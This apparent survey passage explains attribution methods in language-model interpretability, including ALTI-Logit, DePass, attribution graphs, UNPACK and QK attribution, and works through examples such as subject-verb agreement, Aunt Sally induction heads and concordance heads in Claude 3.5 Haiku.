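After "A report about the Impressionists", the verb has to agree with "report", although "Impressionists" is closer and plural. GPT-2 small gives " has" a probability of 2.2% and " have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, asked which words produce a difference like this.

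Each head's contribution splits into one part for every position it attends to. Ferrando and colleagues add up these parts over all the heads in a layer. Leaving out normalisation and biases, position j then contributes the following amount to the prediction at the last position t:

Δ_j = (u_has − u_have) · Σ_heads a_tj W_OV x_j

This is the contrastive version of the method, because it splits a logit difference and not a single logit.

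The simplest way to score each word is to add up its position's Δ over all layers. This assumes that the stream at "report" still represents only "report" in the last layer. But earlier attention layers have moved information between positions, so by then the stream at "Impressionists" may contain a good deal about "report".

Ferrando and colleagues correct for this with a method they call ALTI-Logit. It treats each state as a weighted average of the states one layer below, with weights that sum to 1. Multiplying these weights layer by layer gives the proportion of each state that comes from each input word, and the method divides Δ_j in those proportions:

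score of word s in one layer = Σ_j (share of word s in state j) × Δ_j

In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so its share of the logit is 5 + 1 = 6.

On the Impressionists prompt, ALTI-Logit attributed the prediction to "report". Three common methods, one that deletes each word in turn and two based on gradients, didn't identify "report", and their results differed from one another.

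### Testing the scores against grammar

For a larger test, Ferrando and colleagues used sentence pairs in which a grammatical rule determines the right continuation, and marked the word that the rule depends on. They ranked the words of each prompt by score and took 1 divided by the rank of the first marked word, so a method that always puts it first scores 1. These are some of the averages for GPT-2 small, where distance is the number of tokens between the marked word and the prediction:

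| Task | Distance | Without mixing correction | ALTI-Logit | Best of the three other methods | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with a nearby subject | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Verb agrees with a distant subject | 16.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Noun agrees with "this" or "these" | 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| "Even" permits "also" but not "ever" | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
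| Indirect object | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The correction improves scores most on subject-verb agreement and worsens them when the marked word comes directly before the prediction. On the "even" sentences, ALTI-Logit did worse than a random order. The paper's claim that its methods consistently align better is true of the average over each collection of sentences, but not of every task.

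Agreement with grammar is also indirect evidence of which words the model depends on. Deleting a word measures that dependence more directly, although the remaining sentence may be odd. Deletion scored only 0.56 on the nearby subjects, so either the odd sentences distorted the test or GPT-2 small doesn't always depend on the word specified by the grammatical rule.

The mixing proportions are also coarse, because a state's proportions are the same for every output token. If half of the state at "Impressionists" came from "report", then "report" gets half of that state's Δ, even if what it supplied has nothing to do with singular and plural.

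ALTI-Logit also divides only attention's contribution to the logit among the input words, leaving the MLPs' contributions unassigned. This matters for subject-verb agreement because Ferrando and colleagues found an MLP neuron in the twelfth layer that raises the logits of singular verbs relative to plural ones when the subject is singular. The neuron's contribution depends on the subject but isn't included in any word's score.

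### Carrying each word's part forward

*DePass* (the name is short for "decomposed forward pass") addresses both problems by following vectors rather than proportions. It splits the state at every position into one part per input word. At the start, the part for "report" is the embedding of "report" at that word's own position and zero everywhere else. The parts then go through each layer together:

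- Normalisation divides every part by the scale that the model computed for the whole state.
- Each attention head keeps its original attention weights a_ij. It multiplies the "report" part at every position by W_OV, averages the results with those weights, and adds them to the "report" part at position i.
- Each MLP neuron keeps its original activation, and the method divides the neuron's output among the parts.

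The last step needs a rule, because a neuron's output isn't a linear function of its input. If f is the neuron's input vector and p_m is the part for word m, then word m gets the fraction

exp(f · p_m) / Σ_n exp(f · p_n)

At the end, the parts split the output logit exactly, as components do in direct logit attribution.

Suppose, for example, that three words contribute 3, 0 and −1 to a neuron's input, and the neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is 2, which the rule splits into 1.87, 0.09 and 0.03 (these add up to 2 before rounding). The second and third words get small positive shares, even though the second contributed nothing and the third reduced the neuron's input. Any rule whose fractions sum to 1 would also give an exact total, so the exact total is not evidence for this particular split.

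The evidence has to come from interventions. In Llama-2-13b-chat, masking the highest-scoring tokens in factual and indirect-object prompts lowered the probability of the right answer substantially more than masking the tokens chosen by any of six gradient-based or attention-based methods. In the reverse test, which kept only the highest-scoring tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. In Llama-2-7b-chat, removing the highest-scoring heads and neurons also lowered accuracy more than removing those chosen by the other methods.

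A further test put false information before a question, which lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 57.5% to 10.2% on one dataset. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful states and used the decomposed forward pass to find which words drove its score. Masking those words raised accuracy to 43.1%. An earlier method, which applies such a classifier to the state at each word's own position, reached 25.7% with the same number of masked words. Tracing the score back to its source helped in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions were both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA.

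Like a single logit, a word's score doesn't show whether the word favors one output token over others. In a prompt about an artist who lives in Berlin, "capital" contributed 5.27 to the logit of "Germany" and "Berlin" contributed 3.48, perhaps because "capital" raises the logits of many countries.

### Attribution graphs: steps between word and logit

A score for "Berlin" doesn't show the steps between the input and the output. To show them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with features that people can try to label. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the real MLP outputs with few features active at once. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had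 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. They also trained transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

With these features in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model kept the same top token on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the model was at least 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, they therefore make two changes. At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction, as a constant. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. All activations and output logits on that prompt then match the original model exactly.

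The result is a graph. The output logits are its end nodes, the token embeddings are starting points, and the active features lie in between. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation times a fixed number, which sums over every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads' OV circuits. The edges are linear because the features have taken over the MLPs' non-linear step, and freezing has removed the other non-linearities. A feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. (*circuit-tracer*, an open-source package, computes such graphs for models with trained transcoders.)

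Error nodes are the constants that Ameisen and colleagues add back. They influence later features and logits but have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. On one prompt, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input words and the rest to error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the input words' share was 37%. On a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

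A more successful graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the letters D, A and G in their proper places, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts by changing where heads attend. The graph leaves out such effects because attention is frozen, but Kamath and colleagues later added them to graphs of this kind.

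To check the graphs, they changed features in the original model. For example, reversing the sign of the "Digital" or "Analytics" features weakened the features for "DA". Across 20 prompts, they also removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72.

That figure looks better than it is. The experiments froze attention, so they could not detect effects that pass through attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that freezing attention makes direct effects between two features almost certain to match the graph, so the real test is whether the graph predicts effects that pass through a third feature. In a broader comparison, they perturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew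 considerably over further layers, so short paths in a graph have better support than long ones.

### Tracing queries and keys as well

In the indirect-object task, the second "John" matters mostly because it changes the name movers' queries, and with them the attention weights. A method that freezes those weights can't measure this effect. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes UNPACK, which also traces influence through the attention weights, using a single run and no interventions or second network.

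UNPACK treats attention heads and MLPs as the same operation, a weighted read from a list:

output = φ(S) U

For an attention head, the list contains positions, S holds the attention logits, φ is the softmax and U holds the value vectors. For an MLP, the list contains neurons, S holds each neuron's input, φ is the activation function and U holds the vectors that the neurons write.

The trace starts with each component's direct contribution to the output logit, or to a logit difference. It divides this credit among the positions or neurons that the component read from, in proportion to what each one supplied. It then divides each share among the earlier components that made that position or neuron score highly. The input to the scoring function S is a sum of earlier outputs, so each output has a definite share of the score. The two steps repeat until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

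A head's score depends on both a key and a query. The simplest variants of UNPACK follow only the key and treat the query as given. The fuller variants divide the credit into equal thirds, one for the components that contribute to the key at the attended position, one for those that contribute to the query, and one for those that contribute to the value.

On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, the three key-only variants gave the indirect object the most credit on 1% to 21% of prompts, while the three fuller variants did so on 51% to 97%. However, nothing in the model justifies giving each of the three routes a third of the credit.

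A high score for "Mary" when the answer is " Mary" isn't very informative, because heads copy the name from there and credit flows back to it whether or not the rest of the circuit is active. (The same applies to ALTI-Logit's perfect score on this task.) Chen and colleagues therefore traced the logit of the subject minus that of the indirect object, " John" minus " Mary", and compared the two places where "John" occurs. For a baseline, they used prompts with three different names. The best variant gave these results, as percentages of all positive credit:

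| Prompt | Position | Logit traced | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" occurs twice | First "John" | " John" | 22.2 |
| "John" occurs twice | Second "John" | " John" | 7.3 |
| Three different names | Third name | The third name | 23.9 |
| Three different names | Third name | Another name | 8.7 |

A name in the position of the second "John" normally gets plenty of credit for its own logit, but when it repeats an earlier name, it gets no more than it would for an unrelated name's logit. Copying alone can't explain this drop in credit. It fits the known circuit, in which the second "John" signals that John is the name to avoid. The first "John" also got more credit than the second in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, though the gap was much narrower at 2.8 billion than at the neighbouring sizes.

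The trace can also start from a head instead of a logit. Chen and colleagues traced the name movers' queries back to the components behind them, and the top-ranked head was typically an S-inhibition head. Two other links from Wang and colleagues' circuit also ranked near the top. But each ranking covered only the route (query, key or value) that the earlier work had already identified. Without that filter, MLPs and early heads score high simply because many paths run through them. On an unstudied task, a researcher wouldn't know which filter to apply, and Chen and colleagues tested only this one task.

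Dividing credit by shares also becomes unstable when positive and negative shares nearly cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9 to a score of 1, they get 10 times and −9 times the incoming credit. Chen and colleagues limit this by keeping the divisor from becoming too small, but the credit then no longer adds up exactly. In a check on 10 prompts, the setting without this limit was the only one that conserved all the credit, but it gave the least sensible answer. It gave the indirect object −0.6% of the credit and ranked it above the second mention of the subject on only half of the prompts, compared with 32.1% and 100% for their usual setting.

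Another difficulty is that Chen and colleagues define the trace's shares of the attention logit for a single pair of positions. A component that raises the attention logits of every position equally would therefore receive credit, even though its effect cancels in the softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also uses a single run without patching, but it searches for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

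### Is the residual stream linear?

These methods all rely on the residual stream being a sum. John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that researchers read too much into this. Suppose the components add the vectors c_1 to c_n to the stream, and a researcher adds another vector, v, after component q. If the stream were linear in a useful sense, the final state would change by v, or by some simple function of v. Instead it becomes

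h′ = c_1 + … + c_q + v + c′_(q+1) + … + c′_n

Every later component now receives a different input, and its output changes non-linearly because of the MLPs and normalisation. We can't predict these changes from the fact that the outputs add up.

Hewitt adds that the final state of a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on all the others. Every network's final state can therefore be written as such a sum, so writing it that way doesn't show that the network is linear.

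The comparison is correct but leaves out a practical difference. Without residual connections, the sum has only one nonzero term, so splitting it up reveals nothing. In GPT-2 small it has 157 terms, and they show which components wrote the final state. One of Hewitt's supporting points, that an MLP's contribution isn't even linear in its neurons' activations, depends on his formula normalising the MLP's output. GPT-2 and Llama normalise the input instead, so in those models the contribution is linear, and the decomposed forward pass uses this.

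His main point still holds, however, and it limits what an exact decomposition can show. For example, the neuron with inputs of 3, 0 and −1 has an output of 2, which can be split exactly into either 3, 0 and −1 or 1.87, 0.09 and 0.03. Removing the first word's contribution should leave an output of −1 under the first split and about 0.13 under the second, but the neuron actually outputs 0. A decomposition can therefore account for the whole output on one prompt and still be wrong about the next. Ameisen and colleagues compare their replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

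Hewitt accepts that additive changes to the stream often have predictable effects in practice, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easier to learn, and he doesn't claim that methods of this kind fail. He advises judging each method by its results rather than by the architecture. By that standard, masking words or removing features gives stronger evidence than a sum that comes out exactly, and a match with grammar or a known circuit falls in between. Chen and colleagues ran one intervention test on UNPACK. In the Pythia models, they blocked single components' outputs from reaching later heads or MLPs, and within each layer the damage had an average rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.96 with their scores for how strongly components influence one another. They did not remove words to test the credit that the full trace assigns to each one.

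## Why a head attends where it does: feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention, so they can show that a name moved from one position to another, but not why a head attended to that name rather than another word. Kamath and colleagues report that this made the graphs useless for many prompts, because the central step was choosing where to attend. Their remedy, QK attribution, splits an attention logit into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. They tried it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

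### Multiplying out an attention logit

QK attribution needs the residual stream as a sum of features. Kamath and colleagues get this from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild the stream at one layer from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Write d_a for the direction of feature a and f_a(i) for its activation at position i. The streams at the query position i and the key position j are then

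x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) d_a + b + e_i
x_j = Σ_c f_c(j) d_c + b + e_j

where b is a bias vector, the same at every position, and e is the error, or whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Inserting both sums into the formula for the attention logit gives

s_ij = (1/√d_head) [ Σ_a Σ_c f_a(i) f_c(j) d_aᵀ W_QK d_c + all terms that contain b or e ]

Each side has three kinds of parts, so there are nine kinds of terms. The terms add up exactly to the logit because they include the error, and a large error term means that no feature explains that share of the logit. Any normalisation before the head keeps its scale fixed, as before. Kamath and colleagues then sort the terms by size and look up what the features in the largest terms represent.

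In an invented example, the query is at the word "Aunt" and the key is at an earlier "Sally", and each has two active features. Pairing the query features with the key features gives a two-by-two table, where each cell is the product of the two activations and the fixed weight for that pair, d_aᵀ W_QK d_c / √d_head.

| Query-side feature | Key-side "first name", activation 4 | Key-side "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 2 |
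|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next", activation 2 | 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "aunt or uncle", activation 3 | 3 × 4 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 |

The attention logit is 7.4, excluding bias and error. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key deletes the right-hand column and lowers the logit to 4.0.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already used this expansion to trace attention to single features. Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way of finding which heads to apply it to. Lee and colleagues divide up queries and keys differently, without any pre-trained features.

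### Head loadings

A large model has many heads, and most of them contribute nothing to a given step. To find the ones that do, Kamath and colleagues split each edge of an attribution graph among the heads that carry it. For a source feature s at one position and a target feature t in the next layer at another position, the loading of head h is

loading_h = f_s f_t × (d_tᵀ W_OV d_s) × a_ts

with W_OV and the attention weight a_ts taken from that head. The middle factor measures how far the head's OV circuit turns the source feature's direction into the target's. Suppose two heads both put a weight of 0.8 on "Sally", but only one of them has an OV circuit that turns "Sally" into "say Sally". Their attention patterns look the same, yet only that head has a sizeable loading on the edge between these two features.

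The loadings of all heads in a layer add up to the attention part of the edge. If the edge connects two different positions, the attention part is the whole edge, because MLPs and the residual connection don't move information between positions.

This works only between neighbouring layers. Over longer distances, information can pass through one head after another, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 20 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, ten layers allow 21¹⁰ chains, or about 17 trillion. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge crosses just one layer. They gave up the linear edges that transcoders provide, so an edge through an MLP now comes from a gradient and may hold only for the particular prompt.

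### Aunt Sally

An induction head continues a repetition. In a text of the form A B … A, it attends from the second A to the earlier B and raises the output logit of B. Matching the second A with the first would put its attention one position too early, so the head needs information at B about the token before it. In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer (a previous-token head) supplies this by attending from B to the first A and writing into the residual stream at B that the preceding token was A. The induction head's query at the second A can then match the key at B.

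Kamath and colleagues looked for this mechanism in the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The older attribution graph had a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to the output logit of "Sally", which shows little more than that the model copied the name. Head loadings showed that a small set of heads carried this edge. In those heads, two kinds of feature pairs produced most of the attention logit. One kind increases attention to any name, and the other increases attention to names of aunts and uncles.

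To test this, they scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" for the heads with high loadings, between about 3 and 10% of all heads. They changed only the input to these heads' QK circuits, so the OV circuits could still copy the name in full. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

This is a surprisingly large number of heads for such a simple step. Kamath and colleagues suspect self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which supports this explanation.

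Kamath and colleagues also traced how the aunt information reached "Sally". The heads' logits came mainly from a "first name" feature on the query side and a "title before a name" feature on the key side, active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". The heads wrote "the last token was Aunt" into the residual stream at "Sally". This differs from the standard account because the attention depends on features of the words as well as their positions. If the text contained several people with titles, the same pair of features would make "Sally" attend to all of the titles. Something about position would have to favour the nearest one, but they did not study this.

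An example with a longer name shows that one head can combine separate comparisons. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku answers "Sue". A query-side "Mary" feature interacts with a key-side feature for the token after "Mary", and a query-side "name of an aunt or uncle" feature interacts with the same feature on the key side. The mixed pairs, which match the query feature of one comparison with the key feature of the other, contribute little. If the logit were a single query score multiplied by a single key score, at least one mixed pair would have to be large too, so the table of interactions has a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification. Among other things, the query-side bias interacts with key-side name features, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is.

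Kamath and colleagues changed the key in the "Sally" test and the query in a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). Haiku answers "grand" (large), and a limited set of heads carries the edges from features for "small" to features for "large". When they suppressed the query-side "opposite" features in these heads, "grand" became much less likely and the model moved to synonyms of "petit" such as "faible". Suppressing key-side "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect. The same word at the attended position led to an antonym or a synonym depending on the "opposite" features in the query.

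### Finding the correct option

Another prompt asks what year the Second World War ended and offers the choices (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". Again, the older graph showed only that "B" at the output came from "B" in the list.

QK attribution showed that the heads carrying this edge have high attention logits where a "correct answer" feature is active on the key side. Part of the logit comes from the query-side bias, so these heads always favour correct answers. Another part comes from a query-side feature that signals the need for a multiple-choice answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a large positive interaction between this feature and the "correct answer" feature in a typical head of this type.

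Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" feature at option B, and in further runs also injected it at A or C. They report that these tests confirmed the mechanism. They learned less about the feature's origin. It seems to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question, but error nodes hid most of what came from other positions.

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, gives evidence against a "correct answer" feature as the general explanation. The question may come after the options, and an option's position can't contain information about later text, so in general no feature there could mark the option as correct. The post compared the two orders in three combinations of Llama 3 model and question type. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions correctly with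 the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In each combination, nearly the same heads together supplied 80% of the direct effect on the right answer in both orders.

This rules out the feature as the only mechanism in those models, but it doesn't show that the heads attend for the same reason in both orders. Direct effects measure what a head writes, and a head could copy an option's letter in both orders while different feature pairs set its attention logits. The post acknowledges that its analysis couldn't distinguish two such circuits. QK attribution could distinguish them, but Kamath and colleagues applied it to a different model and, in this case, to a prompt with the question first.

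### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when the prompt says red instead. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated one, which is what they had expected it to do.

The researchers traced back from "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features got strong input from the "banana" position, and the features supplying it didn't differ between the prompts in a way that explained the answers. But one set of heads, which the researchers called concordance heads, carried the edge in the yellow case, and another set, the discordance heads, carried it in the red case.

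The concordance heads and discordance heads both attend from the colour word to "banana". In the concordance heads, pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention logit, and pairing "red" with "banana" lowers it. In the discordance heads, these effects are reversed. The model therefore compares the fruit with the colour in the attention logits, and the OV circuits of whichever heads attend then write "plausible" or "discordant".

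On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues injected one "red" feature into the heads' queries and suppressed one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In other runs, scaling the output of a single head of either kind could be enough to flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. One possible reason is that a statement must pass several checks to count as correct but is rejected if it fails one, though they offer this only as an explanation consistent with the results.

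The same heads distinguished a correct sum from an incorrect one. On "18+5=23?", features for numbers five apart were active on the query side and interacted with a feature for "5" on the key side. This interaction raised the attention logit in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads. Replacing 5 with 6 reversed both effects. As with the banana example, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first calculated the answer. They also found that, regardless of the choice of features, the eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues mean that a query tends to match keys with similar content.

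### One logit among many

A list of terms explains the attention logit for a single pair of positions. The attention weight also depends on the logits at all the other positions, so the list doesn't show why the head attended to this position rather than another. Kamath and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method. They can compute the terms for every position, including the negative terms, but have to search by hand for the other positions that matter.

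Sorting terms by size can therefore rank the wrong one first. For example, the invented text about Aunt Sally might also mention a neighbour called Paul, whose name activates "first name" just as strongly but isn't the name of an aunt or uncle.

| Feature pair | Logit at "Sally" | Logit at "Paul" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" and "first name" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| "a name comes next" and "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
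| "aunt or uncle" and "name of an aunt or uncle" | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The largest term is the same at both names, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining 3.4 gives "Sally" about 30 times as much attention as the other name. When "Sally" is compared with a word that isn't a name, though, the first row matters most. As with output logits, the most important term depends on which alternative one subtracts.

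The sign of a term is no guide either. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* computed attention logits between all pairs of features in Llama-3.1-8B, without running the model on any text, and found that the averages were almost uniformly negative at every layer. This doesn't harm the model, because attention depends only on the differences between logits.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a case in which a negative interaction between features changes which option a head attends to most. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when a statement of harmful intent came first. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the correct option in most cases. But in the heads that usually select the answer, a query-side refusal feature interacted with key-side features for harmful phrases and lowered the attention logit. This interaction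 was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Weakening the refusal feature restored most of the correct answers.

This reduction has to be larger at the correct option to make a difference. If it were equal at both options, it would cancel, and the heads would still attend more to the correct one. Consistent with this, strengthening the harm feature at the wrong option also restored many correct answers, although the correct option's features had not changed. An accuracy of 48% is about what guessing would give with two options, which suggests that the heads mostly lost the ability to tell them apart. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

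### From lists of terms to rules

One response to the problem is to fit the attention weights instead of the logits, as *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* does for three layers of GPT-2 small. Much of the variation in attention logits is among positions whose logits are so low that softmax gives them all weights near zero. A method that reproduces queries and keys as closely as possible uses much of its capacity on these differences. The post therefore trained two sets of features, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the weights, and then deleted every feature pair that wasn't needed to do so.

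The procedure left 25,000 to 51,000 of about 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head in a layer, or less than 0.1%. Part of that reduction is trivial, because 80 to 95% of the features never became active, but the procedure also removed 80 to 90% of the pairs of active features.

On indirect-object prompts, the same name-related feature pair explained most of the attention to names in both head 10.0, a name mover, and head 10.7, the copy-suppressing head. So two heads can attend to a name for much the same reason while their OV circuits push its output logit in opposite directions.

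The pairs can also serve as rules about text. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and asked what makes each output feature active. For a query feature q, a key feature k and an output direction u they computed

attention score = d_qᵀ W_QK d_k
value score = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

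When both scores are high, they read the pair as a skip-gram rule, in which k somewhere earlier and q at the current position activate the output feature. One first-layer feature, for example, follows the rule "If … then". For each output feature, they ranked 10,000 pairs, made from the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 best query features for each key feature.

Around 100 such rules describe a majority of the features well, though they work less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the texts on which a feature was most active from texts on which it was completely inactive, with nothing in between.

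Friedman and colleagues also found rules that come from competition between positions. Another key feature, a distractor, may have a higher attention score than k but a negative value score. When present, it draws attention away from k and weakens the output feature. For example, one output feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" occurs earlier in the text. The complete rule therefore includes the absence of "twitter". For skip-gram features, between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained both k and q also contained a distractor. For the first layer, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of other texts, and the output feature weakened with each copy.

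Reading only the texts that activate a feature most strongly is unlikely to reveal such a rule, because those texts usually lack the distractor. A QK attribution for "com" and "://" would not show it either. Some rules depend on counts. One feature in the first layer becomes more active the more often "games" has occurred, because the head spreads its attention over all the occurrences.

### Four heads on ordinary text

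Kamath and colleagues started from prompts and looked for the heads involved. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead started from single heads of Haiku and examined where each one attends across a broad sample of text. They used QK attribution on individual examples.

Feature pairs explained one induction head's attention well. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The top feature pair combines a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then raises the logit of a line break, just as an ordinary induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to. This head is more flexible only because its QK circuit matches sounds instead of identical tokens.

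Another head was already known to help the model track the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it did three unrelated things. It attended from one line break to an earlier one. It attended from the end of a long word to its beginning when the tokeniser had split the word in two. It also connected the two parts of a year, such as 1776, which the tokeniser splits into "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours are also distinct within the head.

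When Luger and colleagues kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. QK attributions for single years did not reveal this limit. They paired a feature for the current suffix, such as "776", with a feature for "1", which was consistent with a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. A list of terms for 1776 contains only the features active on 1776, so it doesn't show how "1" interacts with "987". Collecting more examples of strong attention doesn't help, because those examples leave out the years after 1986. To find the limit, the researchers had to test inputs on which the head might fail to attend.

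Attributions also failed to give a general rule for the head that selects multiple-choice answers, but for a different reason. The texts on which this head was most active included texts with a sentiment to classify and dialogues between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In the examples the researchers examined, the OV circuit copied the content at the attended position, and the attention logit came from two matching features. A key-side feature marked some content as relevant, and a query-side feature indicated that such content was about to follow. But the features were different in each example. The multiple-choice feature in the query never occurred together with the sentiment feature in the key, so the lists of feature pairs had no entry in common.

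Luger and colleagues found the connection in the weights by multiplying the "correct answer" direction by the head's key matrix and checking which other features ended up nearby. These features also mark relevant content. They are almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head does one general job, though they looked at only a handful of examples. If heads in Llama 3 work similarly, one head could use different features to select answers whether the question or the options come first.

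A head that does three things, or one thing through many features, may also be the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the query and key matrices of a small model into simple pieces that usually span several heads, and studies how pairs of these pieces interact.

### A head that avoids a country's own cities

The last head in *HeadVis* attends mostly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues suspected that it does not attend to whatever belongs with the query. From "Madrid", for example, it attends to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The rate expected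 by chance is 20%.

They then took the head's query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities from short separate prompts, subtracted the average query and the average key, and compared the results. The cosine averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, the cosine between a country and its own cities is +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the relation. The +0.01 is not very informative by itself. Subtracting the average query makes the positive and negative values for each city roughly cancel out across all the countries, so one strongly negative value leaves the many others slightly above zero.

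On these figures, the head attends most to the foreign city mainly because the country's own cities have lower attention logits, not because anything raises the foreign city's logit. QK attribution for only the country and the foreign city would miss most of the explanation, which is the negative terms at the other four cities. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that studying one pair of positions at a time, as they did, hides any behaviour that depends on competition between keys.

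The rule explains only part of what the head does. Some of the texts on which it is most active have nothing to do with places, and in others all the places come from the same region. In one text, about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. In the QK attribution, the largest term combined an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. With other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

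An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written the Zambian features into the residual stream at that position. Only those features explain where the later head attends, because the word "a" itself has no connection with Zambia.

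## Splitting attention logits by subspace: bound entities in Llama 3.1 8B

QK attribution requires a trained autoencoder to supply its features, and it may spread one property over many of them. Another approach is to choose a property in advance and look for the part of a head's queries and keys that encodes it. That part is usually a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. Lee and colleagues used this approach on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta in which each head's query and key vectors have 128 numbers each.

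In Lee and colleagues' main task, a prompt puts several objects into lettered boxes, such as a hat in Box O and jam in Box Z, and then asks which box the jam is in. A model could find the answer by order, since the jam was the second object mentioned and so belongs to the second box. It could also use the word "jam" itself, if the residual stream at "Z" contains the information that this box goes with jam. They call these the order-ID and lexical mechanisms. Both lead to Box Z, so neither a correct answer nor a high attention weight on "Z" shows which one the model used.

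### Contrastive covariance

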